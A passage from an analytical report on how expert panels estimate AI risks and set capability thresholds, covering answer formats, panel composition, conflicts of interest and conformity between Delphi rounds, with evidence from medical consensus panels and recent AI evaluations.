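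The researchers left "severe", the level below "catastrophic", ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither. An expert who expected such a loss had to round it up to catastrophic or down to severe, and the results don't show which. They considered adding a level to close the gap but decided it would make the task harder without adding much precision.

Raising the line for catastrophe can only reduce the chance that a loss crosses it, so with the original line, more than 18 of the 24 risks might have reached a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across 10%, and several are close to that mark. False information averaged 12.8% (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). In the scenario with precautions, power centralisation was at 11% and AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with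 human ones) was at 9%. A regulator who acted on power centralisation and ignored misalignment would be relying heavily on where the line was set after a pilot with six people.

The number of levels can also affect the answers. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly, which gives catastrophe 20% on a five-level scale but only 10% on a ten-level one. The highest average in the study was 21.5%. Most of the averages were lower, and this one doesn't show that the experts were guessing, but it is worrying that an expert who knew nothing could give an answer twice the 10% reference level.

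The researchers avoided one anchor by describing the scenario with precautions in a single sentence. A more specific version, such as one giving a percentage of GDP, might have anchored the experts to a number that even specialists would struggle to interpret. But with such a brief description, different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

### Percentages and odds

The answer format matters most when the event is very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, found an example of this in connection with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest about threats to humanity's survival.

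The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humans will go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance" instead. It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The medians in percentages were 750,000 and 600,000 times as high as the medians in odds.

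The follow-up changed two things at once, so the odds format may not explain all of the difference in answers. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, which could make 1% feel like the smallest sensible answer, whereas "one in a million" is a common way to say that something is very unlikely. But the lightning and president examples may also have acted as anchors. Neither set of answers is obviously right, and a better experiment would vary the format and the examples separately.

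The tournament's experts gave a median probability of 3% for AI-caused extinction, and its superforecasters gave 0.38%. One of the institute's researchers expected the answer format to matter less for these groups, since most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect could be thousands of times smaller than in the public survey and still be important. If answering in odds lowered the experts' median by a factor of 100, it would fall from 3% to about 1 in 3,300.

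*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a more general problem with tiny probabilities. People usually treat them as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about the event. A Delphi panel may encourage this overweighting because it asks experts to think about the same event over several rounds.

This makes it risky to compare a panel's direct estimate with a risk threshold far below 1%. If a regulator set a limit on the chance of extinction by 2100 between 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million, the surveyed graduates' estimates would have been above the limit when given in percentages and below it when given in odds. Percentages probably lead a panel to overestimate such risks, which brings in safeguards early. Odds presented with a list of very rare examples could easily lead it to underestimate them and delay safeguards.

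Experts can avoid estimating very small probabilities by splitting a rare event into steps that are each more likely. If three successive steps have chances of 10%, 5% and 2%, the whole sequence has a chance of 1 in 10,000, but no expert has to give a number below 1%. SaferAI's risk models work like this, although errors in the step estimates multiply. When thresholds are built from the steps of an attack, the supplied baseline is a greater worry than the format, so experts are more likely to underestimate what AI adds than to overestimate it.

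### Questions that experts read differently

Murray and colleagues discarded two experts' pilot answers only after discussions confirmed that the experts had misread the question. Other experts understood the question but made different assumptions about details it left out. They wanted to know how well the target defends itself, how skilled the average criminal group is with language models and how long the group has to succeed. "The hardest task that the LLM can solve" could also mean either a task the model solves every time or one it solved once after many attempts.

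It makes sense to discard misreadings, but a facilitator who investigates only odd-looking answers will miss any misreading that produces a plausible number, such as 28% on the easiest task. One expert whose answers stayed in the data first gave 75% for that task, without explanation, and then 30% after the discussion. The supplied baseline implies a 75% chance of failure, so this expert may have estimated the chance of failure instead of success. The expert may also have had a real reason for alarm and dropped it.

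SaferAI's later method gives experts a more precise definition: a model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Whoever applies the threshold then has to use the same definition. If the panel had reliable success in mind but testers count a model that succeeds once in ten attempts, the safeguards will start earlier than the panel's estimates justify. They will start too late if testers wait for reliable success when the panel was thinking of occasional success.

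Sometimes clearer wording would not have been enough. One of the 24 risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues was harm to AI systems themselves. Their scale had no category for it, so they told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the framing more than a view of the risk, and the researchers left this risk out of their main charts.

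### What might help

SaferAI asks experts for their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, hoping that thinking about both ends of the range will make them less attached to the first number that came to mind. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* tested this by having some people give their best guess before the range and others after it. The order made no reliable difference to accuracy. Analysts still need the ranges for their simulations, but they shouldn't count on them to remove an anchor, especially since an expert who has just read "25%" may build the whole range around it.

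Changing the order of the questions looks more promising. A fully random order would be confusing when the questions describe steadily more capable models, so a facilitator could give half the experts the tasks from easy to hard and the other half from hard to easy. Averaging the two halves' answers should cancel some of the effect of order, and comparing them would show how large that effect is. The experts have to answer before any discussion, because otherwise a difference between the halves might only reflect what each group talked about.

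The same method works for baselines. Suppose half the panel sees a credible estimate of 15% and the other half a credible estimate of 35%, and their average answers are 32% and 40%. Raising the baseline by 20 points raised the average answer by 8 points, so the pull is 40%. By the formula above, both halves would have answered about 43% with no baseline. In a panel of nine experts, ordinary disagreement would hide a difference of 8 points, so the facilitator might have to run the test beforehand on a larger group of less specialised people.

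A small panel can at least ask its experts for their own estimate for a world without AI before showing them anyone else's. This adds one question, and if the experts' figure is far from the supplied one, the facilitator can find out why before asking what AI would add.

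## Who sits on the panel

Inviting different people can change a panel's answer, even when every question is well worded. Virologists, company engineers, security consultants and professional forecasters bring different knowledge to a question about AI, and often different interests. Readers will find it hard to check how much the choice of panelists affected an estimate, because it is rarely published alongside one from a different panel.

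### How the mix sets the average

If the facilitator averages the answers, the result is each subgroup's average weighted by its share of the seats. With two subgroups:

panel average = s × A + (1 − s) × B

Here A is the first group's average, s is its share of the panel, and B is the other group's average. If the share changes, the result moves by the difference between the two averages multiplied by the change in share, even if no one changes their mind.

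The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supplies a realistic gap. The experts' median for AI-caused extinction, 3%, was about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that every expert answers 3%, every superforecaster answers 0.38%, and a regulator has set a limit of 1%. A panel of 20 would then report:

| Experts | Superforecasters | Panel average | Panel median |
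|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.90% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 15 | 1.04% | 0.38% |
| 9 | 11 | 1.56% | 0.38% |
| 11 | 9 | 1.82% | 3.00% |
| 20 | 0 | 3.00% | 3.00% |

Replacing one superforecaster with one expert raises the average from 0.90% to 1.04%, which is over the limit. The median doesn't change with that swap, but it rises eightfold when the experts go from nine seats to eleven. Real answers are more spread out, so a real median would change more gradually, but it would still depend on who sits on the panel.

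The gap doesn't show which group is right. People who study AI risk know more about how the harm might happen, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to enter the field. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly soon, none of them about extinction, and they have tended to underestimate progress in AI.

Saeri and colleagues chose domain experts for their study of 24 AI risks because they thought generalists would lack the knowledge to tell the risks apart. They accepted that this might make the estimates less well calibrated, since domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Their figures are far above those from forecasting tournaments, where estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. However, the tournaments required about 800 million deaths for a catastrophe and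 the study required only a million, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from who was asked.

They also report that their panel's estimates were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This is some reassurance about the general scale, but it is much less useful near a limit, because a regulator would probably treat a 10% chance of catastrophe very differently from a 1% chance.

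### Panels of doctors

Medicine has better evidence on this question, because researchers have asked different groups of doctors to judge the same cases. Much of this evidence comes from the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, in which panelists rate how appropriate a treatment is for each type of case on a scale from 1 to 9. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the treatment is inappropriate, and ratings of 7 to 9 mean it is appropriate.

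*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that RAND ran in 1990 and 1991. Members of both panels rated spinal manipulation for low back pain, first alone and then together. One panel had only chiropractors, who perform the treatment, and the other had both chiropractors and medical doctors. Both panels were more likely to call manipulation inappropriate than appropriate, but the chiropractors' panel called it appropriate more often. Because there was only one panel of each kind, some of the difference could be due to the individual members.

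Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, compared specialties within a single nine-member panel instead of comparing separate panels. The panel rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Across 782 types of case, the three vascular surgeons gave an average appropriateness rating of 5.1, and the six other doctors gave 4.5. The panel also rated whether surgery was necessary for 221 types of case, where the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the other doctors 5.8.

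By the formula above, the whole panel's average rating for necessity was about 6.13. With six surgeons and three others, it would have been about 6.47. The shift is only a third of a point on a nine-point scale, but it applies across hundreds of types of case, and any close to a cut-off could change category.

The surgeons' professional societies had published recommendations for the same operation that differed markedly from the panel's ratings. Herrin and colleagues traced this difference to the split inside the panel, where the surgeons agreed with the societies more than the other doctors did. Someone who saw only the panel's summary would have mistaken this division between surgeons and other doctors for a disagreement between two bodies of experts.

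These results fit a wider pattern. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) combined 22 studies comparing members within a group and 30 comparing groups. **Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it more favourably than doctors who don't.** People whose work would be judged by a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. The review found no clear pattern by country, and little general evidence that any characteristic other than specialty mattered. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels with several specialties because such panels can take in a wider range of opinion, which is a weaker claim than saying they are more accurate.

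Many studies in this field treat every rating as a separate observation, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. A surgeon who is keen on operating will rate hundreds of cases a little too high, but those ratings all reflect the same bias. In the aneurysm study, the ratings for all 782 types of case came from nine people.

The studies also can't separate self-interest from experience. Surgeons earn money from operations, but they have also watched patients recover and may have chosen surgery because they believed in it. The employer may matter too. For uncomplicated cases, American doctors rated coronary angiography, a scan that often leads to angioplasty or bypass surgery, more favourably if their hospitals offered those treatments.

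### The luck of the draw

Even panels with the same mix of specialties can disagree. For *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) set up three nine-member panels for hysterectomy and three for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Specialty societies nominated candidates, and the researchers chose members from among them by stratified random sampling, which keeps the mix similar across panels. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios.

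The heart panels agreed on 94% to 96% of scenarios when they sorted them into inappropriate and not inappropriate. The hysterectomy panels agreed on 70%, 74% and 88%. These percentages overstate the agreement, because two panels that both rate most scenarios as not inappropriate will agree on most of them by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for inappropriate use was only 0.52 for the heart procedure and 0.51 for hysterectomy.

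In an invented example, two panels rate the same 200 scenarios and each calls ten of them inappropriate, but only five are on both lists. The panels agree on 190 of the 200 scenarios, or 95%. Yet half of the scenarios on each list are missing from the other, and kappa is about 0.47.

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning it was about twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%. The researchers concluded that the criteria could help compare populations but should not be used alone to direct an individual patient's care.

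That result is worrying for AI thresholds, which also depend on picking out a few dangerous cases. SaferAI's ransomware panel had nine members, like each medical panel, and SaferAI had no second human panel to compare it with. The two small discussion groups in its earlier pilot disagreed with each other.

Panels that vary like this can still be useful. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared a panel's ratings of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck with the results of later randomised trials. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 types of case, which covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, and refuted none. AI panels will seldom have such trials to check their judgements against.

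### Whether developers resemble surgeons

Releasing a model is an AI company's nearest equivalent to performing a procedure. If its staff judge releases the way surgeons judge procedures, they will rate a release as safer than other experts would. A panel with many of them would underestimate the harm AI adds, and safeguards would come late. The finding about performance criteria applies even more closely, because capability thresholds are criteria that developers have to meet, sometimes by delaying a product.

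The comparison has limits, because some people join AI companies out of fear of the technology and a wish to work on its safety. A company may also gain from a reputation for building extremely powerful models, which gives it some reason to overstate what a model can do. Researchers could put the same questions to a panel of developers and a panel of outsiders, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment for AI thresholds.

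Safety researchers also have a stake in the result. Their grants and jobs depend partly on other people believing that AI is dangerous, and many of them build the tests and safeguards that a threshold would require. This puts them in a similar position to doctors who perform the procedure they are rating. Going by the medical evidence, they would favour safeguards more than other experts do, and a panel of mostly safety researchers might set thresholds too low. The same could be true of the biodefence specialists whom Anterola and colleagues want on biological panels. But if a facilitator excluded everyone with a stake, few people who understood the question would be left.

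### Who joined the 272-expert study

Saeri and colleagues required panelists to have at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They found people through their professional networks, a database of authors and conference attendees, and nominations from other participants. Experts could also nominate themselves through a public form.

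Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America, while 17 people were in Asia and two in Africa. The medical review is somewhat reassuring about this imbalance because it found no consistent differences by country. But doctors rating an operation are judging something fairly similar everywhere, which may not be true of people estimating harm to jobs or democracy.

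The nine company employees made up about 4% of the panel. If everyone had answered a question and the other members' average was 20%, nine answers of 0% would have lowered the overall average only to 19.2%. The employees' interests could therefore hardly have distorted the results, but any knowledge that only they had would have affected the average just as little. They could have shared that knowledge in their written reasons, which the researchers circulated anonymously, though confidentiality agreements might have stopped them.

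Self-nomination is a bigger concern because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They traced 163 participants to the database and the nominations, which suggests that the other 109 or so, about 40%, came through the public form or the team's networks. If that group's answers were five percentage points higher than everyone else's, they would raise the average by two points, enough to lift a risk from 9% to 11%. A regulator with a 10% limit would then act on a risk that the other members had placed below it.

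The experts also chose which risks to rate, so each risk effectively had its own panel. The largest, with 163 people, rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. The panel for weapons and cyberattacks had 84 people, and the one for environmental harm had 34. These two panels each estimated a 12% chance of catastrophe from their risk with precautions in place. Many people who rated one risk may not have rated the other, so the matching estimates don't mean that one group of experts considered them equally dangerous.

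One result suggests that specialists aren't always the most alarmed about their own subject. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list of risks, and overreliance on AI came eighth. It ranked only twentieth by severity among the people who claimed expertise in it. The two questions were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is a reason to ask both specialists and non-specialists before assuming which way a panel of specialists leans.

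### Access to unreleased models

Keeping company staff off a panel avoids an obvious conflict of interest but excludes most of the people who have used the models in question. Developers often test a model for months before the public sees it, so an outside panel may be estimating the danger of an older model. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies also rely on internal tests that outsiders have difficulty verifying.

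A 2026 case involving Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress suggests how much access can matter. As Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote two versions of its August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than double, and the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

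METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. It calculated from the figures there that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outside panel with only the public report might reasonably have guessed 1.5 and concluded that the threshold was some way off.

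METR had much better access than most outsiders get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic declared its threshold met five days after METR published this conclusion.

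METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. This may well be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could have sped up the progress METR was there to assess. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, much as it would otherwise rely on Anthropic's.

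Access to the redacted evidence didn't settle the question either. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Its benchmark analysis gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A panel of insiders would probably have faced similar uncertainty.

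Insiders can also be poor judges of what they see every day. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the company's models. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get calibrated answers from such surveys. A Delphi panel of the same employees could easily have the same problems.

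Independence is a matter of degree too. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models for the work and had the right to redact the results. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. METR was openly critical in this case, though a less established organisation might find that harder.

### Choosing a mixed panel

RAND's medical panels usually balance competing interests. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes a standard panel of five academics and four practising clinicians, chosen so that no specialty dominates. Researchers who study spinal manipulation now do something similar. For two panels in 2015, described in *The impact of patient preferences and costs*, they deliberately recruited some clinicians who used manipulation and some who didn't.

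A German panel on bowel cancer care offers a more detailed model. Its organisers invited open applications and received 77, according to *Evaluating the Quality of Colorectal Cancer Care*. They picked 14 members using criteria set in advance to cover the relevant disciplines, and drew lots between equally qualified candidates. Two members represented patients. Everyone had to declare conflicts of interest in writing. No radiation oncologist applied, so the organisers had the specialists' professional society nominate one to advise the panel. If they had relied on applicants alone, the panel would have had no input from a specialist in one of the main treatments for the disease.

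The organisers of an AI panel could copy most of this. For a panel on cyberattacks, they might reserve seats for model developers, people who defend company networks, investigators of past attacks and forecasters before considering individual candidates. Drawing lots would make it harder for a facilitator to favour people with convenient views.

Government AI institutes could supply some of the missing inside knowledge, because they test certain models before release and don't sell any. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists specialists from the British and Korean institutes among its 272 expert panelists. Company employees could also take part as witnesses, answering the panel's questions in writing without giving estimates. METR's interviews at Anthropic worked roughly like this. Companies could still influence the outcome by choosing what to reveal.

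No mix of experts is neutral. Giving AI developers three of nine seats gives them a third of the weight in the panel's average, and there is no accepted way to work out whether they should have a third, a tenth or none. Balancing the groups also can't correct an error they all make.

### Disclosing interests and reporting by subgroup

If a facilitator publishes each subgroup's estimate, readers can decide how much weight to give each one. The table at the start of this section could be made only because the tournament's organisers reported the experts and superforecasters separately. If they had published one pooled figure, nobody could have seen that it depended on how many of each they had recruited. Herrin and colleagues similarly warn that medical panels' summary ratings can hide marked disagreements between well-defined groups.

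Saeri and colleagues were fairly open about who was involved. They list the affiliations of 188 authors, many of whom sat on the panel, and say that some panelists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. Readers can also see that two contributing authors work for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study. According to the paper, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the data or analysis.

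But the paper gives no separate estimates for industry, government and academia. Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limited the influence of individual interests. Anonymity may help an employee disagree with the company's position, but aggregate reporting doesn't limit the influence of a biased answer, which counts just as much in an average when nobody can see it. The researchers have put their data online, so others may be able to compare the three groups if the files record where each expert works.

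Reporting by subgroup can conflict with anonymity, especially on small panels. If one of nine members works for an AI company, the "industry estimate" is that person's answer. Publishing the average with and without the employee also reveals it, because anyone can calculate the answer from the two averages. Saeri and colleagues wanted at least ten ratings before treating a result as stable. They had nine company employees, who would have fallen short even if all of them had answered the same question.

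For small panels, the facilitator could use broader groups, dividing members into those with a financial interest in AI and those without one. Or the facilitator could report only whether the threshold would change if the panel left out members with a declared interest. This protects individual answers fairly well and tells a regulator what matters most. If the threshold would change, the regulator knows that the decision depends on whose judgment to trust.

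None of these measures shows how much the result depends on who agreed to take part. The only direct test is to recruit a second panel with the same mix of experts and ask it the same questions, as Shekelle and colleagues did. That would be hard for AI, where SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to get one panel of nine. A second panel would be most worthwhile when the first panel's estimate falls close to the limit, because a different nine people could easily have put the threshold somewhere else.

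## Feedback between rounds and pressure to conform

After the first round, experts on a Delphi panel see the others' answers, and many change their own. They may think their colleagues know something they don't, or they may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with the group. *A normative theory of luck* calls these the informational and normative aspects of social influence. Learning from colleagues can make a panel more accurate, though not if the colleagues were guessing too. Conforming just to fit in produces agreement without new knowledge. Someone who sees only the final answers can't tell whether the experts learned from each other or conformed.

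### What revision does to the average

A simple formula describes how an expert revises an estimate:

new answer = (1 − w) × old answer + w × group answer

Here w is the weight the expert gives to the group's answer, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it outright.

Suppose four experts answer 1, 2, 3 and 10, which gives a mean of 4. The facilitator shows them the mean, and all four move halfway towards it. They now answer 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 7. The gap between the lowest and highest answers has halved, but the mean is still 4. This always happens when everyone has the same w and sees the mean, because the people above it come down by as much in total as the people below it go up. **A panel can move a long way towards agreement without its answer becoming any more accurate.**

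The mean changes if some experts move more than others. If four experts answer 1, 2, 3 and 10, the mean is 4. If only the last expert then moves, halfway to the mean, that answer becomes 7 and the mean falls to 3.25. The new mean is closer to the truth if the true value is 2, but further from it if the true value is 10.

The result also depends on which average the facilitator shows. Many show the median, which in this example is 2.5:

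| | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 2.5, 3, 3.5, 7 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 1.75, 2.25, 2.75, 6.25 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Only the last expert moves, halfway to the mean | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3.25 | 2.5 |

If the facilitator shows one kind of average and reports the other, the reported figure can shift even though nobody has learned anything.

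Individual experts can get closer to the truth while the panel stands still. If the truth is 2 and everyone moves halfway to the mean, the experts' average squared error falls from 16.5 to about 7.1, but the mean is exactly as wrong as before. The diversity prediction theorem explains why:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers

In the example, this is 16.5 − 12.5 = 4 in the first round and 7.125 − 3.125 = 4 in the second. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) concludes that interaction helps a group only if the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

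Individual panel members can become more accurate between rounds even if the panel's average doesn't. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants in groups of six estimated a proportion three times and could react to each other between estimates. The median error of individual participants fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of that gain would have appeared even if every group's mean hadn't changed.

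Lopsided answers like those in the example are common. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* found that people's first answers to 32 questions typically had a long tail of very high estimates. Experts' estimates of the number of attackers or the damage per attack could easily look similar, since these can't fall below zero but have no obvious upper limit. The mean then depends heavily on a few high answers. If the people who gave them move furthest toward the group, the panel's estimate of harm falls and safeguards come later. This may correct the estimate, since some very high answers are mistakes, but it may also remove the panel's only well-informed answer.

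### Experiments on crowds

Psychologists have tested how social influence affects people's estimates, using questions with known answers. The best-known example is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), by Lorenz and colleagues, in which 144 people answered simple estimation questions over several rounds. Some learned nothing about the others' answers, some saw the average, and some saw everyone's estimates.

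Lorenz and colleagues report that seeing other people's answers made estimates less diverse without reducing the group's error. The truth ended up towards the edge of the range of estimates, so the range became a worse guide for outsiders. People also became more confident after their answers converged, although they were no more accurate.

The four experts above show how the range of answers can mislead. Their first answers run from 1 to 10, a range that includes a true value of 2. After two rounds of moving halfway to the mean, their answers run from 3.25 to 5.5, which no longer includes the true value.

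Pressure to conform is a particular danger for the biological threshold that Anterola and colleagues sketched. Under that threshold, safeguards start once the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success passes a set level. If the experts conform, the simulated range narrows and its 90th percentile falls. Safeguards could then come late even if the panel's central estimate hasn't changed.

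Later researchers have disputed how general the damage is. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) concludes from a mathematical analysis that seeing the group's average has no direct effect on how wise a crowd is. Whether it helps depends on how spread out and how accurate the first estimates were.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence could clearly help a group. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network (where everyone has similar influence), a centralised network (where one person reaches far more people than the rest) or a control condition. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of calories in food. Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks. They got worse in the centralised ones, according to Northwestern University's *How does network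 structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

Feedback can improve a group's average estimate because people whose first estimates are further from the truth typically revise them more, which moves the average towards the more accurate estimates. In *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) proved more generally that influence improves a group's estimate if the more accurate members have relatively more power over the result. Members gain this power by being harder to sway and better connected.

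Even a decentralised network does not guarantee better estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that the effect of social influence depended on how the network's shape combined with the distribution of first estimates, so a network that improves estimates on one question may worsen them on another.

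A classical Delphi panel resembles a decentralised network, because each expert's answer counts once in a summary that everyone sees. A live discussion can become centralised if one person does most of the talking. It is harder to tell whether the experts with accurate estimates would keep them on an AI panel when others disagree. People who guess the calories in a meal probably have some idea of how good their guesses are, because they have read food labels for years. Nobody has had that kind of practice at estimating how much an AI model would help a terrorist, so even accurate experts may not know how far to trust their own estimates.

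SaferAI's ransomware panel offers a little evidence on this. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's mean, as they might if they took the disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts seem to have been much less sure when they were far from the mean, while others seem to have been about as sure as usual.

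Murray and colleagues treat a high correlation as rational, assuming all the experts have equal access to information. But people usually recruit a mixed panel because its members know different things. An investigator who has seen a new kind of attack has good reason to give an unusual answer with a narrow range, and would score badly on this measure.

### Trials of feedback in health panels

Medical researchers have randomised the feedback that panel members receive. Most of their experiments were run in panels of patients and health professionals choosing a core outcome set, the minimum list of results that every clinical trial of a treatment should report. Panel members rate the importance of each possible outcome from 1 to 9, see a summary of the scores and rate the outcomes again. There is no correct list, so these experiments can show how feedback changes a panel's answer but not whether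 the change is an improvement.

In *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings*, Campbell, Hann and colleagues (1999) report an early trial of panel feedback in which physicians and healthcare managers judged measures of primary care quality. Some saw feedback only from their own profession, and others saw it from the whole panel. The type of feedback changed which measures the panelists rated as valid.

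Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, tested the idea again with about 675 patients and professionals. Their panels dealt with bowel cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. Half the participants saw only their own group's first-round scores, and half saw the patients' and professionals' scores separately.

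The type of feedback made almost no difference to how often people changed their scores or by how much. In most of the groups they re-rated about half the items. But it did affect where they ended up. Patients and professionals agreed more about which items to keep when they had seen each other's scores:

| Panel | Agreement after own group's scores only | Agreement after both groups' scores |
|---|---|---|
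| Bowel cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 65% | 78% |

One item from the bowel cancer panel shows how this agreement can remove a symptom that patients care about. In the first round, patients rated the importance of "passing blood" 7 on average, and professionals rated it 5. Of the patients who then saw only other patients' scores, 79% rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' scores. An item needed 70% to stay on the list, so "passing blood" would have been dropped if patients had seen both groups' scores but kept if they had seen only other patients' scores.

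The patients may have learned that bleeding was less important than they thought, or they may have deferred to doctors. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and some of its results fit neither. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' scores were then less likely to call it essential than patients who hadn't. With little more than 40 patients in each half, chance probably accounts for part of the pattern.

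MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, found no meaningful difference between types of feedback on a prostate cancer panel. They tested the same two kinds and a third, which pooled everyone's scores. But patients and professionals had already agreed on 84% to 91% of outcomes in the first round, which left little disagreement for feedback to reduce. In the trials by Brookes and colleagues, feedback also tended to have a larger effect where the two groups began further apart. AI panels are more likely to resemble those trials, because AI experts and superforecasters start far apart.

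MacLennan and colleagues also asked people why they had changed their scores. Of the 110 who gave a reason, 51% mentioned having had time to reflect and 33% mentioned other people's scores. Fish and colleagues found both motives in three similar panels, along with "vicarious thinking", their term for trying to see an outcome from somebody else's point of view. The 33% is probably an underestimate, because people are not always aware of what influenced them and some may not like to admit being swayed by others.

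Experts can also change their answers because they have thought more about the question, so it is hard to tell how much of the movement comes from feedback. None of these trials had a group that answered again without seeing any scores. RAND's almanac test included one, and feedback made little difference to how far the answers converged. Researchers could add such a group to an AI panel with little extra work by showing a random third of the experts only their own earlier answers.

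### Two groups that reached opposite conclusions

In SaferAI's pilot study, researchers split the cybersecurity experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. They put people from the same organisation into different groups and included people from the public and private sectors in each. Both groups read the same material and answered the same questions.

The experts wrote down their estimates privately, but the discussion was not anonymous. They could see one another's figures and then talked in a moderated online meeting. On the first and easiest task, Group A's estimates ranged from 27% to 35% before the discussion and from 28% to 29% after it. The expert at 35% had argued that a model able to take apart malicious code could "very likely create a similar piece of malware", though one that defenders would easily detect. After five minutes of discussion, this expert lowered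 the estimate to 28%. In Group B, the expert who had started at 75%, possibly after misreading the question, came down to 30%.

Murray and colleagues describe how the groups then settled on opposite rationales. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that hacking puzzles are tidy, isolated problems and real malware development is messy, so a model that solves the puzzles would add little. The average estimates, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published, show the split opening up:

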